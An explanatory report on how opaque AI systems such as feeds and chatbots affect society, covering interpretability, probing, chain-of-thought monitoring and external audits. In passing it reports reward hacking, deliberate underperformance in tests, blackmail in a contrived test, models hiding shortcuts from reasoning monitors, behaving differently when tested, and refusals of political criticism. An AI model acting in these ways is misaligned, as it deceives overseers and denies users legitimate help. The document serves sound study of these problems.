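# Understanding how black-box AI systems and people affect each other in society

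## What makes an AI system a black box, and what its interaction with people consists of

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can observe, but they cannot read or follow how it turns one into the other. Researchers call this property opacity. Many AI systems in daily use are black boxes, such as those that order social media posts, suggest products, pick driving routes, or answer questions in a chat window. A recommender is a system that selects or orders items for each user, whether posts, products or routes, and a feed algorithm is the recommender behind a social media feed.

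The opacity of AI systems is a bigger problem because the systems and their users influence each other. A recommender affects what people read and buy and which routes they drive, and companies then use records of those choices to train its next version. Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Coevolution*, describe this cycle as a feedback loop and argue that researchers know little about its effects on society. Anyone trying to explain the effects of such a system therefore faces two unknowns, the model and its users, which keep changing each other.

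### Learned models and written programs

A programmer can keep old posts out of a feed by writing a rule that drops anything older than 48 hours. Anyone who reads code can find that rule and predict that it will drop a week-old post.

Engineers build a learned model differently. They set up a neural network, in effect a very long formula containing millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A training program feeds the network an example, compares the output with the desired answer, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. For a language model, the kind behind chatbots, the example is a stretch of text and the desired answer is the next token (a word or a piece of one). For a feed algorithm, the example is a user and a post, and the desired answer is what the user did with the post.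 Nobody chooses the value of any single parameter. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) states that developers need only design the training process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the resulting mechanisms.

A company can have every parameter of a model and still not know why it gave a particular output. Its engineers can rerun the arithmetic and get the same result, but they lack an explanation of what the arithmetic is doing that is short enough for a person to use. Inspecting the network's units one by one does not provide that explanation, because single units tend to respond to several kinds of input.

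Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a small example. Researchers at the company, which develops the chatbot Claude, traced how one of its models added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the rough size of the sum, another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. They could tell that this account was wrong only by examining the model's internal computation. Their technique captured only a fraction of that computation, and interpreting the results took a few hours of human effort for a prompt of a few dozen words.

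Interpretability research, which explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings, was still far from complete in mid-2026. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), existing approaches explain only parts of processes that are simpler than the models' higher abilities. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) states that no systematic mathematical theory yet explains how large networks form concepts or predicts which forms of reasoning will appear at a given scale.

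### Three sources of opacity

In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons why a system may be unreadable: deliberate secrecy, the observer's lack of technical literacy, and the scale and complexity of learned models. The social network X, formerly Twitter, illustrates all three, because it has published parts of its recommender code several times since 2023.

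Disclosure can remove opacity caused by secrecy. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the code that X released in 2025 backwards from the finished feed. They found 13 dead ends, where the running system depends on a model, service, list or setting that the release does not contain. For instance, the code marks down posts from accounts the viewer does not follow by a default factor of 0.75, but X can override that default in production, so readers cannot tell how large the reduction is in practice. Publishing the live value would close this gap, though outsiders would still have to trust that the published code is the code that runs. X made a similar disclosure about its ranking weights, which set how much a predicted like or reply counts towards a post's position. The weights appeared to be missing when X published new code in January 2026, and the company released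 them in August.

Publishing a system's source code does little for readers who cannot program. The 2025 release ran to about 615,000 lines, mostly in the programming languages Scala and Java. These readers need a plain-language explanation, and the European Union's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, requires platforms to set out the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language.

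Neither remedy addresses the third source. In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, a comment on the January 2026 release, the computational social scientist Gregor Wiedemann argued that the new code was less revealing than it looked. Earlier versions contained readable signs of favouritism, such as code that singled out Elon Musk's posts. In the newer system a learned model does the ranking, so any such preference would be in its parameters. Wiedemann believes that the model has learned to prefer content that makes people angry. He may be right, but no one can confirm or refute this from the code or a plain-language summary of it. Doing so would take interpretability research, experiments on the system's behaviour, or a simpler model.

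### The steps of an interaction

An interaction between a person and an AI system has four parts: what the person brings, what the system outputs, what the person does next, and what the system later learns from it.

Take a user who opens the "For You" feed on X. She brings mostly a record of her earlier behaviour, namely the posts she liked, answered or shared and the accounts she follows. The documentation that X (2026) issued with its code in May describes what follows. The system collects candidate posts, some from accounts she follows and some from a similarity search across the platform, and removes duplicates, old posts and posts by people she has blocked. A neural network then estimates, for each remaining post, the probability that she will take each of fifteen actions. Liking, replying and sharing are among them, and so are muting, blocking and reporting. A formula combines the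 estimates into one score:

score = sum over all actions of (weight of the action × predicted probability of the action)

Welcome actions have positive weights, and unwelcome ones, such as blocking, have negative weights. The system makes some adjustments, for example to stop one author from filling the screen, then sorts the posts by score and shows her the top of the list.

Whatever she does next becomes data, even if she only lingers over a video. The system adds her new actions to her history, so her next feed may differ even though no model parameter has changed. More slowly, the company retrains the model on the accumulated records of many users, which can change everyone's feed. Outsiders do not know how often platforms retrain their models, as Pedreschi and colleagues point out, so they cannot tell how quickly users and the model affect each other.

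A man might ask a chatbot whether a cough that has lasted three weeks needs a doctor. His input is the question as he words it and anything he typed earlier in the conversation. He leaves out some facts, perhaps that he smokes. The model produces its answer token by token, each one depending on the text so far. He may then ask a follow-up question, push for a more reassuring answer, go to the doctor, or do nothing. The company has a record of any follow-up question but usually not of a visit to the doctor, the step that matters most to his health.

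A chatbot's parameters stay fixed during a conversation, and the user's messages change only the model's input. The developer may later train a new version partly on users' conversations or ratings. Chatbot-written text can also reach new models indirectly, because people post it on the web and developers gather web text for training. Pedreschi and colleagues cite studies in which language models lost linguistic diversity after further training on machine-written text, and they expect the effect to spread as such text accumulates.

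### Four levels of outcome

Pedreschi and colleagues sort the effects that a single interaction can have into four levels. Individual outcomes affect users. Item outcomes affect the things recommended or generated, such as posts, products or rides. Model outcomes are changes in the system itself in response to what users choose. Systemic outcomes, such as polarisation or congestion, occur across a group or a society as a whole.

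A case from 2017 shows all four kinds of outcome. Google Maps, Waze and Apple Maps sent drivers off congested highways and through Leonia, a small town in New Jersey. The individual outcome was the shorter trip each driver wanted. The item outcome was that the suggested routes filled with cars. This changed travel times on those streets, and because navigation services use travel times to recommend routes, their later suggestions could change too, which is a model outcome. The systemic outcome was a traffic jam so bad that residents could not get out of their driveways, whether or not they had ever used the apps.

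An AI system can also have opposite effects at different levels, such as the individual and the group. Online shops often recommend what similar customers bought, which may widen the range of things each customer buys while narrowing the range that customers buy as a group. Suppose ten people each buy one record, all different, and the shop then persuades each of them to add the same hit. Each person now has two different records instead of one, but the hit accounts for half of all sales. Researchers would find more diversity if they looked only at individual customers, and less if they looked only at total sales.

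### Why prediction fails

Forecasting any of these outcomes is hard for several reasons, and a cure for one leaves the rest in place.

The most familiar reason for calling an AI system a black box is that nobody knows the model's function, the rule that takes its inputs to its outputs, in a form they can reason with. Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019) warn in *Machine behaviour* that source code, even when available, can give too little power to predict what a system will do. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decisions as knowing its mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal with it.

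Someone who met that standard would still need the inputs, which differ from user to user. Two people who open X at the same moment get different feeds because their histories differ, and a chatbot may answer the same question differently at the end of two different conversations. A researcher who tests a feed with an invented account learns what the system shows that account, which may differ from what it shows real users.

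Platforms tend to adjust their ranking weights frequently, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, written after the 2023 release. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) reports that the weights X published in August 2026 cut the value of a reply from 13.5 to 5.0. Under the formula above, a post with a one-in-ten chance of drawing a reply used to get 1.35 points from that term and now gets 0.5, even if the post and the reader are the same. The posts in that study had circulated under the 2023-era algorithm, so its findings rest on a reconstruction of a system that X has since replaced.

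People also adapt to AI systems. *Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments in which people cooperated less once they knew they were dealing with bots, and notes that merely suspecting a machine is present can change how people behave. Disclosing how a system works can also change behaviour. Bekavac and Mayer report that after X updated its public code in 2025, bloggers searched it for ways to reach a larger audience. A forecast based on how people behaved before they knew a system's rules may fail once they know them.

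Finally, small effects on individuals can combine into effects that can't be seen in any individual case. Rahwan and colleagues observe that a little political misinformation seen by a few people may hardly affect a society, while its spread through a social network may affect it substantially. In a simulation that Pedreschi and colleagues describe, navigation services could lengthen journeys and raise emissions once the share of drivers using them passed a threshold. The experience of early users, before that threshold was reached, would have given no warning. Working out whether such effects grow or die out requires the mathematics of feedback loops.

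### How a randomised experiment isolates a cause

Researchers who cannot predict what a feed will do may still be able to measure what it did. Comparing people who use an algorithmic feed with people who chose a chronological one is unreliable, because the two groups differed before the comparison began. Those who switched to the chronological feed may be older, more interested in politics, or more suspicious of the company.

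A randomised experiment removes this difficulty by using chance to assign people to conditions. If the groups are large enough, they resemble each other on average in every respect, including those nobody thought to record. Researchers can then attribute a later difference between the groups to the condition, provided it is larger than chance would produce. Suppose 1,000 people get each kind of feed, and 30 per cent of one group and 25 per cent of the other later share a political post. With groups of that size, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about four percentage points, so a gap of five is fair evidence that the feed made a difference.

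Twitter ran an experiment on its own users and found that the personalised feed substantially amplified political messages, those from mainstream right-wing parties more than those from the left. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) have since tested X's feed by switching the algorithm on for some users and off for others.

The method works on a black box because it requires only changing a condition and observing what follows. However, the result does not show why the feed had its effect, and it strictly applies only to the people and the version of the system tested. Many designs also require direct access to a platform's users and recommender, which companies rarely grant. Systemic outcomes are even harder to measure. For example, if a feed algorithm leads politicians to write angrier posts, people in both groups will read them, and comparing the groups will miss that part of the effect.

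### Five views and three questions

Researchers, companies and regulators disagree about how to study the ways black-box AI systems and people affect each other. Interpretability researchers want to explain a model's behaviour by examining its internal workings. Auditors prefer to test deployed systems using only their inputs and outputs. Others, including Pedreschi and Tsvetkova, hold that people and machines form one system and that studying either alone will miss the outcomes that matter. Some would rely on the companies, which already hold usage data (records of what people and a system said or did to each other) and could measure effects at a scale no outsider can match. Others think outsiders need a legal right to such data. The Digital Services Act already gives vetted researchers, those approved under the Act, a right to obtain non-public data from very large platforms and search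 engines.

Much of the disagreement depends on three questions that evidence can answer. The first is whether explanations of a model help people predict its behaviour and correct its mistakes. If they do not, there is much less practical reason to open the model. The second is whether outsiders can measure a feed's effect on its users without the company's help, which affects how much they need a right to data. The third is whether a chatbot's effect on people can be seen in the conversations that companies store, or only in what people do afterwards.

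## The case for opening the model

Suppose a court refuses a man bail partly because a computer program scored him as high risk. He can see the score, and perhaps the form it was based on. Unless someone can read the program, he cannot find out which answer on the form counted against him, so he cannot show that it was wrong or irrelevant. People who want to open the model argue from cases like his that, as long as it stays closed, we can only guess at the AI's side of every interaction between a person and an AI system. Some would build models simple enough to read from the start, while others accept large learned models and develop tools for looking inside them.

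### Models simple enough to read

The best-known argument for simple models comes from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She objects to a common practice in which a company builds a black box, fits a simpler model that imitates it, and presents the imitation as an explanation. If the imitation matched the black box in every case, the company could use the imitation instead. So the imitation must be wrong in some cases, and its users do not know which. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90 per cent of the time is wrong about one person in ten.

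Even close agreement between two models can mislead, because they can reach the same predictions from different facts. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted their own model to COMPAS scores and accused COMPAS of depending on race, because race helped predict the scores even after they accounted for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. She argues that ProPublica's model had the wrong mathematical form and could have picked up race as a stand-in for something else.

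A complicated secret formula also makes mistakes more likely. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, which people type in by hand. If they mistype 1 per cent of the entries, about 73 per cent of forms will contain at least one error. The score also does not account for how serious the current charge is. Judges have to consider that themselves, and Rudin suspects that many do not know it is missing.

She sets against COMPAS a model that an algorithm called CORELS learned from Florida court data. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person

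- is male and aged 18 to 20, or
- is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or
- has more than three prior offences.

For everyone else it predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County, Florida, its rates of correct and false alarms are similar to those of COMPAS. CORELS searches for the list of rules that makes the following sum as small as possible:

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

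The number λ (lambda) sets how much an extra rule must reduce the error rate to be included in the list. If λ is 0.01, the rule must reduce it by at least one percentage point. There are far too many possible lists to check one by one, but theorems about the problem let the program discard most of them without examining them. It found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

Rudin argues that simple models can match black boxes in accuracy because a finite set of data rarely singles out one best model. Many models, some very different from one another, come close to the best accuracy, and she calls this collection the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a model that people can read, though her argument does not guarantee one for any given problem. Her evidence is that very different algorithms often perform about equally well on the same data.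 In a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. The team gained more by reading the models, which exposed faults in the data that it could then repair. In a 2018 credit-scoring competition, the organisers asked for a black box plus an explanation, but one team instead submitted an interpretable model that did just as well.

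COMPAS is weaker evidence than it looks. By Rudin's own account, experts designed it by hand, and its documentation suggests that people could understand it if the company published it. The comparison with CORELS therefore shows that keeping COMPAS secret did not make it more accurate. The credit competition is a better test of whether complexity improves accuracy.

### Why simple models have not replaced language models

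Rudin limits her argument mainly to high-stakes decisions, and it is strongest for structured data, in which each input, such as age or number of arrests, has its own meaning. In these cases, the harm from a bad decision outweighs the extra work of building a readable model. *The Secrets of Machine Learning (2019)* contrasts high-stakes decisions with the low-stakes tasks for which the field developed its methods, such as reading handwriting and placing online advertisements. A social media feed fits neither category well. Showing one person one post has very low stakes, but a feed algorithm makes so many of these decisions that their combined effect on a society may be large.

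A language model takes in raw text, where each word's contribution depends on the words around it, and produces more text, whereas COMPAS only has to produce a score. Nobody has found a short list of rules that can answer a question about a three-week cough. The Rashomon argument gives no reason to expect one, because it applies to problems that many different kinds of model already solve about equally well.

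Rudin thinks interpretability can extend beyond tables of data. She describes an image classifier that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph, such as the head or throat, with typical parts from its training pictures and adding up the similarities. The classifier was about as accurate as the ordinary network it was derived from. People can read the comparison, but a neural network still determines what counts as similar.

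Companies also have a financial reason to keep their models secret. They can charge for each prediction from a secret model but hardly for three rules that anyone can copy, and they do not pay when a prisoner serves too long because of a wrong score. Rudin therefore proposes that the law forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. Such a law could remove COMPAS from the courts but would not affect chatbots, which have no equally capable interpretable alternative.

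### Reading a language model's activations

Researchers who want to understand a chatbot therefore have to study a network that nobody designed to be readable. They start with its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a particular text. Each layer of the network produces a list of activations for each token. In LLaMa2Chat-13B, a chatbot that Meta released openly in 2023, each list has 5,120 numbers. The parameters are the same for every user, but the activations change with every conversation, so any information the model has picked up about a particular user must be in the activations.

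Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked in LLaMa2Chat's activations for an estimate of who the user is. They found no suitable collection of conversations in which the user's age, gender, education and economic status were known, so they had two language models write 13,900 conversations, each with an imaginary user of an assigned type. They added an unfinished sentence to the end of each conversation ("I think the age of this user is"), ran the text through LLaMa2Chat, and recorded the activations at the last token.

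They then trained a linear probe, a small formula that turns a list of activations into a probability:

p = σ(θ · x), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the list of 5,120 activations and θ (theta) is a list of 5,120 weights. The dot means that the probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The function σ converts that sum into a probability between 0 and 1. A sum of 0 gives 0.5, a sum of 2 gives 0.88, and a sum of −2 gives 0.12. Training adjusts the probe's weights, without changing the chatbot, until the probability is high for, say, older adults and low for everyone else.

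The best probes identified gender correctly in 94 per cent of conversations held back from training and age in 98 per cent, with education and economic status in between. Accuracy generally rose in the later layers, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the probes were detecting information the model had inferred, beyond the words of the conversation.

Rudin's complaint about imitations applies to probes as well. A probe is a second model, and it might pick up a trace of the user's age that plays no part in the chatbot's answers. To find out, the researchers changed the activations and looked at what happened to the answers, a technique called steering:

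new x = x + N × v

The list v is a direction in the activations that corresponds to one end of an attribute, such as high economic status, and N sets how hard to push. Chen and colleagues set N to 8 in ten of the model's layers and repeated the push until the answer was complete, without changing the user's words. For each attribute, they asked the model 30 questions, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event, and produced two answers to each by pushing in opposite directions. Another model, GPT-4, then tried to match each answer to the direction of the push. It was right for 93 to 100 per cent of the questions, compared with about half for guessing.

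These steering directions came from a separate set of probes, trained on activations at the end of the user's message. The probes that read an attribute most accurately were somewhat worse at steering it, succeeding 80 to 93 per cent of the time. A researcher can therefore read an attribute accurately without having found the best description of how the model uses it.

### A hidden estimate that changes the answer

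Steering also had effects that nobody would guess from the formula. When the researchers asked about transport to Hawaii, the chatbot suggested both direct and connecting flights. After they set the user's economic status to low, it said that no direct flights were available. A user who received only the second answer would have had no reason to suspect that the chatbot could also give a contradictory one.

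This means that a chatbot forms an estimate of the person before it answers her question, and she neither supplied that estimate nor can see it. An outside tester could look for it by adding hints of wealth or poverty to the question, but the hints would change the wording as well as the estimate. Steering changes only the estimate, so it is a cleaner test of whether the estimate affects the answer.

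Chen and colleagues then built a display that showed four such estimates beside the chat and let people change them, and 19 people tried it. After six turns of conversation, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78 per cent of the time on average. Over all turns, they were right more often for men (70.4 per cent) than for women (58.6 per cent). One man kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the display showed that the model had classified him as a woman. Although the estimate was wrong, it accurately reflected how the chatbot was treating him. The same man asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, moved his economic status towards low, and got an eight-day itinerary. Three participants noticed fuller answers when they set their gender to male.

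The researchers had not expected the shortened holiday, so opening the model showed them something they had not thought to test. But the evidence is narrow. It comes from one model that is now old, probes trained on imaginary users, and a small number of highly educated participants. Controlled experiments are needed to test whether displays like this help people predict and correct a model.

### Results on newer models

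Research on newer and larger models has produced some clear findings but left large gaps. Anthropic now uses probes to help monitor its models during training. In Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, activations that researchers interpret as "desperation" rose before the model began to exploit flaws in its scoring and fell after it succeeded. This timing is useful because a signal that comes before the behaviour could serve as a warning.

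Other probes have been less reliable. In research at the UK AI Security Institute on models that deliberately underperform in tests, probes for deception did well at first, while a monitor that saw only outward behaviour did worse as the tasks got harder. When researchers moved on to larger models and harder tasks, the probes' performance fell too. Probes also detect only what someone has decided to look for. Chen and colleagues trained probes for four attributes, so they found estimates of only those four. A fifth attribute might have mattered more to the answers, and their method would not have detected it.

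Knowing that a model has a trait is also easier than knowing where the trait came from. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports on three odd traits that Google's Gemini had after fine-tuning: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived test. In fine-tuning, developers train a model on example answers, which in this case another model (the "teacher") had written. For certain small sets of prompts, replacing the teacher's answers with a different model's removed the blackmail and the date confusion, but deleting the prompts altogether did not. The cause was therefore largely in the teacher's answers, though the team still could not say which examples, or what about them, carried the traits. Engels and Nanda work on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, and even they got this far by comparing training data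 and its results, without reading activations.

### Written reasoning, a cheaper window

Tracing a model's internal computation is slow, even for a short prompt. Developers train many current models to write out their steps before they answer, and this text, usually called a chain of thought, is much quicker to read. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, treats it as a change in the black-box problem itself, since observers can now examine more than the final output. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak and colleagues, 2025) calls it a unique opportunity for safety, but warns that some misbehaviour will still go unnoticed.

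OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) tested whether GPT-4o could catch reward hacking by reading the reasoning that a stronger model, o3-mini, wrote during programming tasks. In reward hacking, a model gets a high score through a shortcut, such as satisfying the tests without solving the problem. The researchers found that reading the reasoning can be far more effective at catching this than watching actions and outputs alone, even though GPT-4o was the weaker model.

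But a model's written reasoning is also output, and it may not match the computation that produced the answer. AI Digest's *What's your AI thinking?* describes work from 2023 in which models' reasoning matched their answers better on harder tasks, probably because a model needs the written steps to solve a hard task. If so, written reasoning is least informative about things a model can do without writing them down. The kind of guess about a user's income that Chen and colleagues found is probably one of these things.

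Training can also make a model's written reasoning a less reliable guide to what it does. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google that accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

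Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the passage behind this result from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The 61 per cent refers to how often hacking-related words appeared. Over the same period, the features of solutions associated with reward hacking became 26 per cent more common. If that is a rough measure of the number of shortcuts, a run that began with 100 would have ended with 126, and the number left unmentioned would have risen from about 11 to about 46. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have concluded that it was cheating much less, when it was cheating more. In a comparable run, after Google had removed the visibility of the reasoning, talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which points to the penalty as the cause. The run was small and did not feed into any production model, so the exact figures may not apply to one.

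OpenAI's researchers had seen the same pattern a year earlier. According to *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on their study, models under enough of this pressure learn to hide their intent in their written reasoning. Developers who know the danger can still train on written reasoning by accident, as Anthropic has. The critique *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that observers may then mistake deliberate misbehaviour for an innocent error.

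The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In *Suspicious Minds*, Winter (2026) takes this as a reason to insist that developers not sacrifice scrutiny for new capabilities.

### Whether a readable model would be enough

If every court in Florida adopted the three rules that CORELS found, anyone could work out any defendant's prediction by hand. But nobody could tell from the rules how often judges would follow them, or whether judges would treat 19-year-olds more harshly once a computer's prediction supported their suspicions. Rudin herself notes that explaining how a model works is different from explaining how the world works.

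The gap widens when many people use a system at once. A navigation service could have jammed the streets of Leonia even if its formula had been published and easy to read, because the jam depended on how many drivers followed its directions. Likewise, X's published source code doesn't show how posts affect the people who read them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem for chatbots. The man who was offered dresses would have welcomed a stereotyped answer for men, but they note that giving individuals the biases they want may conflict with serving society as a whole. Their study doesn't address that conflict, and activations could not resolve it because they record only what happens inside the model, not what happens among its users.

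People may also be able to manage without reading the model at all. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, proposes that doctors and soldiers at first treat opaque AI systems somewhat as handlers treat dogs. A handler relies on training and long acquaintance, without knowing anything about the dog's neurons. The comparison is reasonable for a system that stays the same, but it suits a chatbot less well because the developer can replace the model overnight, leaving the user familiar with a system that no longer exists.

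Advocates of opening the model can accept most of this and still argue that some behaviour may be visible only inside it. If a fault appears in one conversation in 100,000, a tester who runs 10,000 conversations has about a one in ten chance of seeing it, while a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would produce it about 1,000 times daily. A model might also behave well whenever a conversation looks like a test. In either case, a researcher who could find the mechanism behind the behaviour would not have to wait for it to appear.

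There is some evidence that this can work. Jordan Taylor, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, gave his personal view in May 2026 that when developers build a hidden goal into a model, investigators can usually find it, for instance by examining the model's internals. He added that the model must be able to detect the goal in itself, and he suspects that oversight is easy now compared with how hard it will become. Planted goals may also be easier to find than ones that arise unplanned in training.

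Google's silent shortcuts suggest a limit to the reply. The company could count shortcuts that the written reasoning left out because the hacking was visible in the solutions themselves. That check depends on someone being able to inspect the finished product. A traveller who is told that there are no direct flights to Hawaii has only the answer, which looks like any other answer.

Chen and colleagues chose LLaMa2Chat because anyone could download it and record its activations. The companies behind the most widely used chatbots don't make their models' activations public, so for now only their staff and outsiders they approve can study them.

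## The case for testing systems from outside

A company can keep its model's activations private, but anyone with an account can ask the chatbot a question and write down the answer. Supporters of outside testing want to use this access to establish what a system does by observing it in many situations, even if nobody can yet explain how it does it. Biologists learned a great deal about animals this way long before they could record from a single brain cell.

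### Studying machines as ethologists study animals

*Machine behaviour*, a 2019 article in *Nature* by Iyad Rahwan and 22 colleagues from fields including biology, economics, psychology and computer science, states the idea most fully. It proposes studying AI systems as ethologists study animals, as a class of actors with characteristic patterns of behaviour that depend on their surroundings. Rahwan and his colleagues object that the people who study AI systems are mostly the people who build them, and that builders mainly check whether a system does its intended job. A benchmark might show that a feed algorithm predicts clicks accurately without showing whether it also helps rumours spread. In an essay for the magazine *Nautilus*, Rahwan and his co-author Manuel Cebrian ask readers to imagine that only physiologists studied human behaviour, including stock markets.

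The programme takes its questions from Nikolaas Tinbergen, who shared the 1973 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine for founding ethology. Tinbergen explained behaviour by its mechanism, its development in the individual, its function and its evolution. Rahwan and colleagues adapt all four explanations to machines. Researchers could use them to study, for example, a feed algorithm that tends to put angry political posts near the top.

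The mechanism behind a feed's tendency to promote angry posts is whatever produces the ranking now, including the model's predictions, the weights on them, the user's history and the posts available at that hour. Its development is how this particular system acquired the tendency. Engineers may have chosen to reward replies, users may have replied most to posts that angered them, and the company may have changed the system again after release. Its function is the consequences that keep the behaviour going. If angry posts hold people's attention and the site sells advertising, the company gains by leaving the ranking alone, and a rival that does not pursue engagement may go out of business. Its evolution is the longer history in which developers copy successful designs and reuse old code, so a feed may reward replies partly because an earlier feed did.

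Interpretability research deals with the mechanism of a behaviour and, to some extent, its development. It cannot explain the behaviour's function, which depends on advertisers and competitors as well as the model. Auditors can use outside tests to find which inputs trigger a behaviour and, if they repeat the tests over the years, roughly when it changed, but these tests cannot show why the company keeps it either.

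Rahwan and colleagues warn that source code may predict behaviour poorly, for several reasons. Even where a mathematical solution exists, it may be too long for anyone to use. The algorithm's surroundings may change, perhaps because of the algorithm itself. And some behaviour appears only when programs interact. Suppose one bookseller's program always charges 1 per cent less than a rival, while the rival's program always charges 27 per cent more than the first. Each round of adjustments multiplies the price by about 1.26, so a £20 book costs nearly £200 after ten rounds. Each program is one readable line, but working out this rise on paper requires both lines.

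The Nautilus essay also draws on the mathematicians Alan Turing and Alonzo Church to argue that people cannot be sure an algorithm has certain properties without running it. This argument is limited because their results rule out only a general method that works for every possible program, and people do prove things about particular programs without running them. Running a program also shows only what it does with the inputs it received.

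Rahwan and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with animals has limits. Engineers can take a machine apart and alter it far more freely than a zoologist can alter a bird, so outside tests need not be the only source of evidence. Describing a system's behaviour also does not shift responsibility to the system, just as an owner is still responsible when their dog bites someone.

### Five methods of external audit

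An external audit is a test of a deployed system by people who do not run it. Auditors have five main methods, which differ in how much control they give over the inputs and how closely the results reflect ordinary use.

The simplest method is to send the system questions directly. The auditor writes the questions, submits them through the ordinary app or an API (an interface that lets one program send requests to another), and records the answers. If two questions differ only in a name, and the answers keep differing over many repetitions, the name caused the difference. The auditor can compare one model under several conditions or several models under the same condition. Direct queries do not show what people ask in practice or what they do with the answers. Tests through an API can also miss instructions and filters that a company adds in its own app.

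Auditors can't question a feed directly, so they create automated accounts and program them to act like users. One account might linger on every video about dieting while another scrolls past them, with everything else the same. The auditor records which posts each account receives and in what order. Even accounts with identical scripts can receive different posts, so a careful auditor runs many copies of each script to measure how much feeds vary by chance. A consistent difference between the two groups beyond that variation is the effect of lingering. These tests don't establish how the feed responds to real people, because people get bored, follow relatives and arrive with years of history.

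Recruited volunteers bring their account histories with them. An auditor might ask 500 people to search for the same election candidate at the same hour, each from their own account, and send in screenshots. The screenshots would show how much the results vary from person to person, but rarely which trait caused the variation, since an older volunteer may also live somewhere else and own a different phone. The auditor would also learn nothing about the people who declined to take part.

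Volunteers can install a browser extension, a small program that runs in their web browser and saves the posts on each page and the clicks that follow. They browse as usual for weeks, and researchers use the records to work out what each person saw and how they responded. Some extensions can also hide or reorder posts before the page appears, so researchers can run randomised experiments without the platform's help, as they have done on X. However, extensions do not record what people do in phone apps or which candidate posts the platform left out.

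In data donation, people download their own records from a company and pass them to researchers, who give the system no new inputs. The files can cover months or years before the study began, so they can show how someone's viewing changed after she first watched a certain kind of video, though not what she would have watched otherwise. They also contain only what the company included, which may be the videos she played but not those she scrolled past. Public datasets of chatbot conversations have a similar weakness.

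### An audit of political criticism

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) is a large recent audit done by querying models directly. The Board, an independent body that rules on what Meta should allow on its platforms, tested ten models from six companies (Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) to find out whether language models are less willing to criticise leaders of countries that punish criticism.

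The Board compared two groups of five places. In Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, the authorities actively enforce laws against criticising them. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US either have no such laws or hardly enforce them. For each place the Board chose four targets: a high office, a named person, a governing institution and the government in general. It then wrote seven requests. Two asked for critical material, namely a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, such as whether the target had done a good job. The last two asked for a text that justified violence against the target and for a limerick that depicted or endorsed it. The Board made each request five times, because the same model can answer the same question differently:

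7 requests × 10 places × 4 targets × 10 models × 5 repetitions = 14,000

The study sent the requests in English in March 2026 from an Australian internet address, using Google's and Microsoft's commercial APIs. It switched off both providers' additional safety filters. It lost 476 responses to technical failures, which left 13,524.

Reviewers labelled 1,090 responses by hand as refusals or non-refusals, and the Board used these labels to tune seven automatic classifiers, one for each request. A limerick that only praised its target counted as a refusal. The classifiers agreed with the human reviewers on 97 per cent of 390 new responses.

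| Request | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Critical flyer or limerick | 14% | 34% |
| Yes-or-no opinion | 41% | 41% |
| Justifying or satirising violence | 94% | 92% |

Only the first row shows a statistically significant difference. After allowing for variation among models, places and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of refusing critical material were 8.6 times as high for restrictive places. The confidence interval runs from 2.75 to 27.1, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

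Refusal rates differed greatly between models. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the Board calls Claude Sonnet 4, refused 16 per cent of requests for critical material about permissive places and 59 per cent about restrictive ones. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused none about permissive places and 30 per cent about restrictive ones, while xAI's Grok 4 Fast refused none in either group. All the models received the same requests about the same countries, so the countries' laws cannot fully explain the results, and how each company built or trained its model must also matter.

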